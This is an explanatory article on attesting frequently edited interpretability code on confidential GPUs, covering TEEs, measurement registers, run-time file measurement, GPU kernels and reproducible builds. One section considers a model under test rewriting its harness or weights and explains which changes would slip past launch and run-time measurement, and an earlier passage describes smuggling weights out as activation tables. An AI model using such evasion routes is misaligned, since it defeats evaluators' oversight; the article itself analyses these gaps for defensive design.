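# Attesting research code that keeps changing on confidential GPUs

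## What does attestation prove, and why is research code a hard case?

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which software a computer has loaded. The computer's hardware takes a cryptographic hash of the software and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The remote party compares the hash with the one it expected before handing over anything valuable. Companies can use attestation to decide which laptops may join a network or which server may receive health records. A newer use is to let outsiders work on an AI developer's model without giving them a copy.

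This arrangement involves three parties. The developer owns the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define the model, and wants to keep them secret. An outside researcher wants to run code on those weights and may also have secrets, such as test questions that lose their value once they leak into training data. The operator, often a cloud company, runs the machine that holds both parties' secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and an AI developer, describes a similar arrangement for everyday use of a model, with a customer's data in place of the researcher's tests. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, the documentation for a commercial service of this kind, recommends "separate, mutually distrusting parties" for the highest security. In practice, one organisation may hold two of the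 roles, and a developer may well run its own machines.

Ordinary access to a model returns text, but some safety research needs the numbers inside the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) list several kinds of evaluation that require the model's weights, including activation probing (reading a model's internal signals) and representation steering (changing those signals to see what happens). They write that, in practice, only evaluators with deep ties to the developer, such as its employees, tend to get that access.

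### The protected machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Even the host operating system's kernel cannot read it, and the hardware disables the breakpoints and traces that an administrator could otherwise use to watch a program run.

Early TEEs such as Intel SGX isolate a single process, so the program often has to be reworked to fit. A confidential virtual machine isolates the whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a researcher can use ordinary Linux and Python. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both work this way. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data when it is written to memory and decrypts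 it when it is read back.

The convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to work. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, include the processor, the TEE's firmware and the code inside the enclave, but not the operator's own system software. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, add the program that checks the attestation at the other end, because the other protections are useless if it accepts the wrong hash. In a confidential virtual machine, the code inside can be an entire operating system plus whatever the researcher has installed on it.

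Large models run on GPUs, and a GPU is separate from the processor, connected by a link that the operator could tap. With a confidential GPU, the protected area extends beyond the processor to the GPU. Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's H100 does this, as far as its closed design allowed. When the GPU starts, it and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine agree on encryption keys. Encrypted data then passes through a shared buffer whose contents the operator can see but not decrypt. The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU because it has to compute on them, and a firewall guards a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory.

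The GPU also signs its own report, which contains its identity, firmware hashes and current security settings. Software in the confidential virtual machine can check this report before using the GPU. The report covers only the GPU's own state, so the processor's attestation has to cover the researcher's program. When Gu and colleagues wrote, the H100 did not yet support several GPUs working together under this protection, which limited the size of the model. NVIDIA now advertises the protection across a full rack of 72 of its newer Rubin GPUs.

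### From a hash to a key

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, give names to the roles in remote attestation. With a secret model they fall out roughly like this:

| Role | Task | Who fills it here |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The confidential virtual machine with its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
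| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Whoever built the software; NVIDIA for its firmware |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | A service that the developer runs or trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The developer before releasing the weights, and the researcher before sending secret tests |

The measurement, *m* = H(*image*), is a cryptographic hash of the software image, recorded as the software loads. The software image is the packaged operating system, libraries and programs from which the environment starts. How much of a research program ends up in *m* depends on the system. Nobody can feasibly find a second image with the same *m*, and changing even one character of the image gives an unrelated *m*. A reference value is the measurement that the verifier expects for software it has decided to trust.

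Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch how a measurement leads to the release of a key. With a freshness check added, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware records *m*, and software inside generates a new key pair. The private half never leaves protected memory.
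3. The key service sends a nonce *n*, an unpredictable number for this one exchange.
4. The hardware returns a signed report that contains *m*, *n* and the public key.
5. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that *n* is the number it just sent, and that *m* matches a reference value.
6. If so, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key under the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave holds the private half that can open it.

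Without the nonce, an operator could replay a report from a machine that was in good order last month. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that the report was signed after the nonce was sent, and the signed values may be much older. The basic measurement of a confidential virtual machine is taken at launch (Intel TDX has further registers that can take later entries), so a report signed a second ago can describe the software as it was this morning. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with a remote-login server left running, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the hash had been sent.

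Birkholz and colleagues allow the verifier's policy to accept any member of a set of reference values, *R*, instead of a single value. Step 5 then checks whether *m* is in *R*. When code changes often, the developer can try to add new values to *R* quickly enough to keep up, or somebody can design the system so that *m* stays the same while the researcher's code changes. The two approaches have quite different drawbacks.

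### What the signature leaves open

If every check succeeds, the developer knows that a particular piece of software was loaded on genuine hardware and that the encrypted connection ends inside that same enclave. The developer still doesn't know whether the software is any good. Xie and colleagues describe this as "code identity, not benignity". A program with a backdoor, or a bug that lets an attacker in, gets a report just as valid as a safe program's.

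The measurement is only a hash, so somebody has to connect it to source code that people can read, normally by rebuilding the software and getting the same hash. Even then, reviewers can miss serious flaws. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues point out that people still find critical vulnerabilities in code, and even in published standards, many years after their first deployment. They conclude that a confidential service cannot rely on every user reviewing the code in advance.

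The claim that the hardware is genuine is also open to some doubt. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack from researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech that requires only physical access and a device placed between the processor and its memory. It can extract keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and with stolen attestation keys an attacker can run AI workloads outside the protection that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are supposed to give. The operator has physical access, so Trask and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. It therefore still matters who runs the machine. A developer who hosts the weights in its own building has less to fear from this attack than a researcher who sends secret tests there.

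Even with perfect hardware, the developer would still have to worry about the code it allows into the enclave. Isolation keeps the operator out but doesn't restrict the programs inside, and a program that studies the weights has to be able to read them. Such a program could copy the weights into its results file a slice at a time, labelled as a table of activations. A compromised library could do this even if the researcher were honest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that the program inside an enclave do nothing with decrypted weights except what is strictly necessary to run the model. They also want the parties to be able to audit its source code, and they advise builders to start from an empty base image and remove every library they can.

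They also cite a report by the research organisation RAND, which strongly recommends confidential computing for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. One of RAND's conditions is that the code inside the TEE be "prespecified, audited, and signed".

Requiring code to be prespecified is awkward for research. If the researcher's script runs unconfined next to the weights, the script and every library it imports are part of the trusted computing base, and the developer has the same reason to inspect them as to inspect the operating system. But the researcher may not want to show the developer everything, because the script can reveal the test.

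### A benchmark run and a day of probing

Some evaluation work meets the condition easily. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a protocol for safety benchmarks in which an auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data beforehand. A TEE starts from a known image and attests to it. The auditor uploads the encrypted test and the developer uploads the encrypted model. The TEE hashes both, runs the test in a sandbox, and outputs one aggregated result and a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data.

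The prototype ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, against a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It was slow, mainly because it used no GPU, but the logic is sound and the speed can be fixed. The code is approved once, before the run, and nobody needs to change it afterwards.

Serving a model to customers is also easy to attest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the program in the enclave is only a loader that decrypts a model and runs it, so one program can serve many models and may seldom need changing. They name interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, as another possible use of confidential computing, but put it outside the scope of their design because their paper is about inference. The loader argument would not apply to interpretability research anyway, because there the model can stay the same for weeks while the program around it changes by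 the hour.

Code that keeps changing is usually developed away from the real data and model. In Google Cloud's sample workflow, the data owners create mock data, the author debugs the program on it, and all parties approve the final version before it runs on real data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that followed the same pattern with a mock model and a mock dataset. This suits a benchmark, whose author mostly needs to know the format of the inputs and outputs, but it suits exploration much less well. A researcher can use a mock model to find a crash or a mismatched array, but not to learn which layer of the real model holds the signal, which they need to know to decide what to write next.

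In the example used from here on, a researcher wants to know whether a developer's model represents internally that a statement is false, even when its text output gives no sign of it. The researcher has a private list of true and false statements and a Python script of a few hundred lines. The script feeds each statement to the model and records the activations at one layer, which are the list of numbers *h* that the layer passes on. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is false. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best fit the labels. If the probe also does well on statements it has not seen, the layer probably carries information related to falsehood.

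The experiment rarely works on the first try. The script reads the activations at the wrong word, so the researcher fixes that. The classifier fails at layer 20 but has some success at layer 24. One suspiciously good score comes from the length of the statements, so the researcher adds a control and runs the script again. In the afternoon, the researcher tries a different kind of classifier and adds a new library for it, which may bring in other libraries. Each change depends on the result before it, and by evening the researcher has edited the script twenty times.

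If the script and its libraries are inside the measured image and *R* holds one approved value, the day's first edit produces a new *m* that doesn't match *R*, and under the six steps above the key service withholds the key. Somebody has to build the new image, somebody at the developer has to decide whether to trust it, and the machine has to go through re-attestation, meaning that it produces new evidence and the verifier checks it. Every later edit requires the same work, and twenty edits a day comes to a hundred in a working week. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues considered even weekly updates to cloud services, which they call common, too frequent for every user to review before deployment.

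Nearly all of those edits are harmless, and a person reading the changed lines would often see this in seconds. The hash doesn't show whether an edit is harmless, because changing a 20 to a 24 alters the measurement as completely as adding a line that writes the weights to the results file.

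## Which parts of a research program does the measurement cover?

Changing a 20 to a 24 in a script alters the measurement only if the hardware hashes the script, and in a confidential virtual machine it often doesn't. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the launch measurement covers the virtual machine's initial memory, not the source files behind the image. At launch, that memory usually holds little besides the virtual machine's firmware, a small program that starts the operating system. Python, its libraries and the researcher's script are still on disk.

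Software that loads later gets into the signed evidence through a chain in which each program hashes the next one before starting it. *Attestation Security*, from the documentation for the open-source attestation tool Keylime, describes the chain on an ordinary server, where the firmware measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system). Trask and colleagues rely on the same kind of chain in their enclave. The chain stops at the first program that hasn't been built to hash what it starts. By default, Linux doesn't hash the programs it starts, and Python doesn't hash the scripts it runs.

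### From the firmware to the script

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP record the chain in different places. A TDX report has one launch measurement, MRTD, and four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. The hardware fixes MRTD when the virtual machine starts. By convention, the boot process records the firmware's settings, the kernel and the kernel's start-up options in the first three registers, and leaves the fourth for software that runs later.

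SEV-SNP has a launch measurement but no run-time registers. The host can include the kernel in the launch measurement by placing hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its command line in the initial memory. The firmware then rejects any file that doesn't match. The host doesn't need to be trusted, because false hashes would produce a launch measurement that the verifier doesn't recognise.

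To measure anything after launch, SEV-SNP needs a virtual TPM. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip with 24 registers for measurements, and a virtual TPM does the same job in software. It has to run where the operating system inside the virtual machine can't tamper with it. SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels within one virtual machine, so a small service at the highest level can host the virtual TPM while Linux runs below it. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) used this arrangement to run Keylime on a confidential virtual machine.

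| Layer | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | Version numbers in the report | Version numbers in the report |
| Virtual machine's firmware | Launch measurement | Launch measurement |
| Kernel, start-up files, command line | Run-time registers, during boot | Launch measurement if the host supplies the hashes, otherwise a virtual TPM |
| Disk image with Python and libraries | Through a root hash on the command line, if the builder adds one | The same |
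| Code that arrives after boot | Fourth run-time register, if software adds it | Virtual TPM, if software adds it |
| GPU kernels | No entry of their own | No entry of their own |

The processor's own firmware is closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can check its contents. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable, partly because the operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. The processor ties the firmware's version to the key that signs the report, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws.

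The root hash in the fourth row lets a short command line cover gigabytes of files. The builder makes the disk read-only, hashes every block, and then hashes the hashes in groups until one is left. This root hash goes on the kernel's command line. Each time the kernel reads a block, it checks the block against this tree of hashes. A measurement of the command line therefore covers every file on the disk, including Python, the libraries and any script the builder put there. If the builder leaves out the root hash, the measurement stops at the kernel and its start-up files, and anything could be on the disk.

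The measurement may also miss containers, which package a program with its libraries. Imamura describes a solution in which a policy lists the hashes of permitted container images, and the attestation report includes a hash of the policy. The developer then learns which containers the machine may run. But a researcher who can open a Python prompt inside a permitted container can still run anything the container allows.

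### Adding an entry to a register

A run-time register holds a single hash, however many items go into it. Software can't write a value to the register directly and can only extend it:

*new* = H(*old* || *digest*)

Here *old* is the register's current value, *digest* is the hash of the new item, || joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function (SHA-384 on TDX).

As a toy example with two-digit numbers, suppose H joins two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97, and the register starts at 00. A library has the digest 41 and the morning's script has the digest 17. Adding the library gives 0041, which leaves 41. Adding the script then gives 4117, which leaves 43. If the script is added first, the register goes to 17, and adding the library then gives 1741, which leaves 92. The final value therefore depends on the order of the entries as well as their contents.

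The researcher then edits the script, and the new version's digest is 18. On a freshly started machine, the register would go from 41 to 44, the remainder of 4118. On the machine that has been running since the morning, the old script's entry is still there, so the register goes from 43 to 50, the remainder of 4318. The two machines are about to run the same script with the same library, but their registers differ.

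The machine sends a log of the digests along with the signed register, because after twenty edits it would be impractical to compare the register with one expected value. The verifier starts from 00, repeats every extension in the log, and checks that the result matches the signed value. Here the log contains 41, 17 and 18, in that order. If somebody deleted the 17 to hide the morning's script, the verifier would get 44 instead of 50.

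In the toy version, an attacker could easily choose a digest that brings the register to any value. This is infeasible with a real hash function, so a program can't erase its own entry from the register and can only add more entries until the machine restarts.

The log makes approval somewhat easier because the set *R* of approved values can hold one hash per file instead of one per complete image. An edit to the script then requires only one new hash and leaves the libraries' hashes unchanged, but somebody still has to decide whether to approve the new one.

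### One edit in four layouts

Python is an interpreter, a program that reads other programs as text and carries out their instructions. The operating system treats a script as a file that Python has opened, much like the researcher's list of true and false statements. Python's own files have the same hash whether the script trains a probe or copies out the weights, because their bytes don't change. The developer can use that hash to confirm that Python will interpret the script's instructions in the usual way, but not to find out what those instructions are.

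The effect of changing layer 20 to layer 24 therefore depends on how the script gets to Python. The table assumes that the image has a root hash and that nothing else on the machine measures files.

| Where the edited line is | Values recorded at launch and boot | Later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Script built into the image | Change | None |
| Script on a separately mounted disk | Stay the same | None |
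| Code typed into a live notebook | Stay the same | None |
| Script hashed by a measured loader | Stay the same | The new script's hash |

If the script is built into the image, editing the script changes the disk's root hash and therefore the kernel's command line. The change appears in one of the registers filled during boot on TDX, and in the launch measurement on SEV-SNP if the host supplied the hashes. The machine has to restart from the new image and load the weights again.

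When the script is on a mounted disk, the image contains only an instruction to run whatever script is there. Encrypting the disk would stop the operator from reading the script, but the developer still wouldn't know what it does. The builder could add a root hash for this disk too, but then every edit would again change a value recorded at boot.

A notebook is even harder to measure because there may be no script file. The researcher types a few lines into a browser, and the notebook sends them to a Python process that is already running. The process keeps variables from earlier lines, so even a saved copy of the notebook may not show what ran or in what order. This suits exploratory work because the researcher can leave the model loaded and try layer 24 a few seconds after layer 20 fails.

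With either the mounted disk or the notebook, the researcher can make all twenty edits without a new measurement. The key service would release the weights because *m* still matches *R*, even to a script that copies them into its results file. These layouts avoid re-attestation only because they leave the script out of the measurement. A developer could accept that only if something in the measured image, such as a sandbox, limited what an arbitrary script can do.

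In the system that Trask and colleagues tested, evaluation code also arrives after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't cover it. Both parties request the enclave's signed hash before uploading their code. PySyft, which manages the enclave and is part of the measured image, doesn't let the code run until both parties have approved it. The hash shows that PySyft is there to enforce this rule, but people still have to approve each new version.

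The measured loader is a small program inside the image that reads the script, hashes it, extends a run-time register with the hash, and only then starts the script. This gives the developer a record of each version without a restart. For the record to be reliable, the loader must run the same bytes it hashed, because otherwise someone could swap the file in between. The image must also offer no other way to start Python. And the loader must handle any code the script brings in, since a harmless-looking script can download more code and execute it.

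Imamura's prototype shows why it matters which program does the hashing. Two Python programs attest to each other. Each one hashes its own source file, puts the hash in TPM register 23 and asks the TPM to sign the result. Imamura acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't establish that the hash matches the script that is running, since a dishonest script could submit the hash of an honest one. Ordinary software can also reset register 23. For real use, Imamura recommends that a trusted component take the measurement and put it in a register that outside software can't reset.

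Recording a script is also different from approving it. A loader that extends the register and then runs the script immediately gives the developer an audit trail. But if the weights are already in memory from the morning's run, the script will have read them before anyone looks at the entry. To prevent this, the loader would have to send the new evidence to the verifier and wait for an answer before each run. The machine would no longer have to restart, but the researcher would still have to wait for approval twenty times a day.

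### Measuring files while the machine runs

Linux already has a general version of the measured loader, called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). This part of the kernel hashes files when programs run or open them, adds each hash to a log and extends a TPM register, normally number 10, with it. A policy file determines which events IMA measures, such as when a program starts, a library loads or the administrator account opens any file.

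If the IMA policy covers only programs that the kernel executes, running `python probe.py` logs Python's hash but not the script's, because the kernel executes Python and Python reads the script. Extending the policy to files that Python reads would capture the script, but also a good deal of data, because the kernel can't distinguish scripts from other text files. Lines typed into a notebook reach Python without passing through a file, so IMA can't hash them under either policy.

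Keylime collects and checks these measurements across many machines. An agent on each machine repeatedly sends the log and a signed copy of the registers to a remote verifier while the machine runs. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that replaying the log reproduces the register values, and compares the entries with its own policy. According to Keylime, the basic policy is a set of "golden" hashes of untampered files. The policy can also list signing keys, so that approval depends on who signed a file. If a measured file isn't on the list, the verifier places the agent in a failed state, according to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*.

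Measuring files seems to add little delay. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested IMA by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that reads many files and starts many programs. The policy covered every executed file and every file read by the administrator account. The compilation ran under that account, so IMA measured every file it read or executed, with no noticeable slowdown. The test ran on ordinary servers rather than confidential virtual machines, where a virtual TPM might add some delay.

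The same work also simulated an attack by running a script whose hash wasn't on the list. Keylime can detect such a violation in under a second and then revoke the keys for the server's network and disk encryption, which cuts the server off. This suits a production server that should never run an unknown script, but the researcher runs scripts with unlisted hashes twenty times a day. Under this policy, the change from layer 20 to layer 24 would cut off the researcher's machine.

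Servers on which nobody is experimenting have this problem too. *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an experimental case study of Keylime. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reviews the study and reports that unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail although nobody had attacked the machine. An update replaces files with newer versions, whose hashes aren't on a list made before the update. The verifier can't distinguish between a security fix from the Linux distributor and a file that an intruder has altered.

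Generating the policy dynamically keeps the list current with updates, which reduces these false alarms. According to Sasaki and colleagues, verification still depends on continuous online monitoring. Dynamic generation works for a distributor's updates because a known publisher can supply hashes with the new files, but nobody publishes hashes for a script the researcher has just written. Automatically adding the researcher's own files to the list would stop the alarms, but it would also approve everything the researcher wrote.

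Ruffin and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that could let an attacker avoid detection by IMA, so a clean log is weaker evidence than a correct signature might suggest.

IMA also has a more basic weakness because it runs inside the kernel it is supposed to help protect. Mao and Chang (2026) note in *PS-UIE* that its results become unreliable if an attacker takes over the guest's operating system. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) write that attestation mainly concerns only a few components, and that a clever attacker can exploit such shallow evidence to mislead the party that relies on it. They argue for evidence in layers, which matters here because a log of Python files is worth little without evidence about the kernel that wrote it.

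Mao and Chang move the decision out of the guest's kernel. Their prototype for SEV-SNP puts a monitor at the highest privilege level, with Linux running below it. When a program asks Linux to make a file executable, a modified kernel passes the request to the monitor. The monitor hashes the content, checks the hash against a list of allowed and denied hashes, and makes the final decision. Unlike a system that only keeps a log, the monitor can block a file before it runs. A trusted party can also send it a new signed list without a restart, and the monitor rejects old lists so that nobody can restore a withdrawn approval.

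The measurement covers only part of a research program. Mao and Chang's method covers main programs, the system component that loads them, and shared libraries. Many Python packages contain compiled shared libraries, which the monitor would check. The rest of each package and the researcher's script are Python text, which Python reads as data without requesting execute permission. The monitor would therefore check the compiled code that multiplies the matrices but not the line of Python that chooses layer 24.

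A just-in-time compiler writes machine instructions directly into memory while the program runs, and Mao and Chang point out that this memory has no file behind it. An attacker who injects code into a running process also creates executable memory of this kind. Research software uses run-time compilation quite heavily, especially for GPUs.

### What the GPU's report adds

The programs that run on a GPU are also called kernels, though they are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. One might multiply two matrices and another might add up a column of numbers. The researcher's script launches many GPU kernels when it runs the model.

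The confidential GPU's signed report doesn't appear to list the kernels that a researcher runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 sequel by Gu, Valdez and colleagues to their study of the H100, describes a report with 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a separate block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. These steps happen before the GPU accepts any confidential work, so the report could not include a kernel that the researcher launches later.

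Kernels reach the GPU by the same encrypted route as other data. The encryption keeps the operator out, but it doesn't stop the script from sending a bad kernel. In their earlier study, Gu and colleagues describe nothing in NVIDIA's software for launching kernels that compares a kernel with an approved version. That software is closed, though, and they could only speculate about some of the steps.

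Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, state more explicitly in *WarpGuard* that the software that launches a kernel does not check whether it is the intended one. They also explain that NVIDIA's GPU memory has no setting that separates code from data, so the GPU can execute instructions from memory that a program has reserved for data. Earlier research systems hash a kernel as it loads, but this doesn't detect an attack that later exploits a memory-handling bug in the intended kernel to redirect its execution.

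A list of approved kernels would be difficult to keep because many kernels don't exist until the script runs. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, compiles a kernel when the script first calls it. PyTorch's torch.compile function speeds up a model by generating new kernels for it, often through Triton. These kernels can depend on the type of GPU and the sizes of the arrays, so if the researcher doubles the number of statements in a batch, the script may produce new kernels even though the model's code hasn't changed. Both tools can also time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so two runs of an unchanged script may produce different kernels.

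Run-time compilation can also affect the measurements on the processor's side. The compilation tools may write compiled helper files to a cache folder and load them as libraries. An IMA policy that covers libraries would record these files, and Keylime would find hashes that aren't on its list. A researcher who compiles a model to speed it up could therefore trigger a false alarm.

WarpGuard identifies each kernel by its contents when the program launches it, then checks whether a policy allows that kernel to run at that point in the program with those settings. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and found moderate slowdowns. They designed it for safety-critical machines whose workloads can be described in advance. It also depends on the operating system and GPU driver being trustworthy, so it couldn't replace the attestation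 beneath it.

The gap in the GPU's report may matter less to the developer if the processor's measurements cover all the code and the developer has approved it. A compiled kernel results from the script, the compiler, the libraries and settings such as the array sizes, so the developer then has some reason to trust the resulting kernels even without their hashes. If the processor's measurements leave out the script, the GPU's report doesn't make up for that omission.

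### Would the hash stop a model that alters its own test?

Trask and colleagues suggest using attestation to protect evaluations from the model being tested, as well as to keep secrets. A model being tested for its ability to carry out cyberattacks might interfere with the test. They speculate that if it tried to change its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that gives it tasks and records its actions), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately.

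A launch measurement would not reflect changes made after launch. If the model rewrote its harness at noon, a report signed at one o'clock would still contain the morning's launch measurement and pass every check. The model would resemble the administrator in Trask and colleagues' remote-login example.

In their own trial, the launch measurement could not have covered the weights, because the weights streamed into the enclave while the software was starting up. Under their procedure, the evaluation code also arrives after launch.

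Run-time measurement would do better in some cases. If the model edited the harness's file and restarted the harness, IMA could record the new hash, provided its policy covered Python scripts, and Keylime could raise an alarm. If the model wrote a compiled program to disk and tried to run it, a monitor like Mao and Chang's could block it. But if the model changed the harness in memory while it was running, neither system would have a new file to hash. Neither system checks the weights in the GPU's memory either. To detect a change there, a program outside the model's reach would have to read and hash billions of numbers repeatedly.

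The machine also wouldn't halt by itself, because a report is only a signed statement. A mismatch has no effect until a verifier requests new evidence and something acts on the verdict. Keylime can revoke keys, but the model would still have its weights in memory and could keep running until somebody shut the machine down. An evaluator worried about tampering would probably benefit more from a read-only disk and a harness in a separate virtual machine that the model can't write to. Attestation could then confirm that both were in place when the test began.

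## Can outsiders rebuild the measured software from its source?

A verifier compares the hash in an attestation report with a reference value that someone must supply. If the researcher builds the image and also sends the developer its hash, a match shows only that the machine loaded what the researcher built. The developer can read the source code that supposedly went into the image, but can't practically read the image itself, which is gigabytes of mostly compiled programs. To trust the hash, the developer needs a way to derive it from the source without relying on the researcher.

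The developer or the cloud company probably built the base image, so the researcher, too, wants to know that nothing in it copies the private list of statements.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. Attackers took over its build server and added code to an update for its network-management product while it was being built. The source repository stayed clean, so reviewing the source couldn't have revealed the change. Attestation wouldn't have helped either if the verifier had taken its reference value from the company, because the company would have hashed the altered update.

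A reproducible build produces bit-for-bit identical output for anyone who runs it from the same source. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, adds that everyone must also use the same build instructions and relevant parts of the build environment, such as the compiler version. If the image has a reproducible build, the developer can build it on its own computer, calculate *m* and add it to *R*, but the two parties' images must match exactly.

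### Why two builds of the same source differ

If the researcher builds the image for the probe and the developer repeats the build four hours later on another computer, the two hashes will probably differ even when both parties are honest. The table lists the usual causes and common remedies. Wilde and colleagues describe most of these causes.

| What varies | How it gets into the output | Common remedy |
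|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The compiler or a packaging tool writes the current time into a file | Use one fixed date for every build |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder that held the source | Build in a fixed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| File order | The build processes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Archive details | An archive stores each file's owner and modification time | Set them to fixed values |
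| Random values | The compiler generates random identifiers | Fix the starting value |
| Uninitialised memory | A program writes out memory that it never filled | Correct the program |
| Library versions | The build downloads whatever version is newest | Fix every version in advance |
| Signatures and secrets | The build creates a key, or signs a file with one | Keep them out of the image |

Levsen puts timestamps first among the causes of differences between builds, followed by build paths. When Python imports a library, it saves a compiled copy that by default contains the source file's modification time. If Python runs while the image is being built, the image can therefore differ between builds even when no library has changed.

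Most of these problems are tedious to fix, but signatures are harder. Typical signature methods need a fresh random number for each signature, and Hugenroth and colleagues warn that a predictable number can reveal the private key. The key may also be stored in a separate security device that an outsider can't use.

Outsiders also cannot rebuild an image that contains a secret, because only people who know the secret can reproduce the image's hash. The usual solution is to deliver secrets after attestation, as the key exchange described earlier does with the weights' decryption key.

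### How far Debian has got

Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, has probably put more work into making its software reproducible from source than anyone. Hugenroth and colleagues write that the project took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Levsen, who has worked on the effort since 2014, reported on the next release in May 2026. A service that tries to rebuild the packages Debian distributes had succeeded with 97.2% of those for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of those that run on any processor.

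Debian also has a harsher test, which varies the build conditions to find out what affects the output. Reproducible Builds, the project that runs this test, lists 95.4% of the next release's packages as reproducible and 3.3% as not, while most of the rest failed to build. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, argues that the easier test matters more to users, who want to know whether anyone can reproduce the programs they run. The easier test also matters more for attestation, because the developer needs to reproduce one particular hash and may copy the original build's folder and date to do so.

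Since May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages that cannot be reproduced, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from moving towards the next release, though Gevers expects some exceptions. Levsen's figures for security updates to the current release are lower, at 82.7% for PC processors. Only 15 source packages account for the failures, but security updates are the packages a verifier most needs to approve quickly.

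Levsen also shows a tool's output for a single computer, where 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. An image with the same packages could still have a reproducible hash if its builder downloaded Debian's compiled packages, checked that the files had not changed, and assembled them in a fixed way. Debian already offers reproducible container and live images. But for the 60 packages, the hash would only identify files that Debian had compiled, and nobody outside Debian could show which source they came from.

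A research image would have many more such files. Python libraries with compiled parts are usually distributed as prebuilt packages, and outsiders can't rebuild much of NVIDIA's GPU software because its source is closed. A developer who reproduces *m* from a list of downloads knows which files the image contains, but somebody also has to rebuild the compiled files to learn which source each one came from.

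### What happened with 115 TEE deployments

Debian's volunteers made reproducibility a goal. Attestation in TEEs depends on it, and Wilde and colleagues investigated how often software made for TEEs can be reproduced. They took 115 deployments from a public list of open-source projects for Intel SGX and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, leaving out projects with no activity since January 2020.

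An outsider can check a rebuild only if the project has published its source and something to compare the result with, either the expected measurement or a released program from which to calculate it. Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked one or both. Wilde and colleagues tried to build the other 27, first from the public instructions and then, if that failed, with the developers' help.

| Outcome | Deployments |
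|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference published | 22 |
| Source only | 59 |
| Reference only | 7 |
| Both published, but no matching rebuild | 17 |
| Matching rebuild with the developers' help | 3 |
| Matching rebuild from public information alone | 7 |

Ten of the 115 deployments were therefore reproducible. They include a key-management service and the system that the messaging service Signal uses to find contacts, but no environment for machine-learning research.

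The kind of TEE made no statistically significant difference. Leaving out academic projects, 6 of 65 SGX deployments were reproducible, 4 of 14 for SEV-SNP and none of 3 for TDX. The build system seemed to matter more:

| Main build system, academic projects excluded | Deployments | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 |
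| Not specified | 57 | 3 |

Bazel, Nix and Yocto make developers specify the exact inputs to a build. A Dockerfile lists the commands for creating a Docker container. These commands can install the latest version of a library, so the same Dockerfile can give different results on different days.

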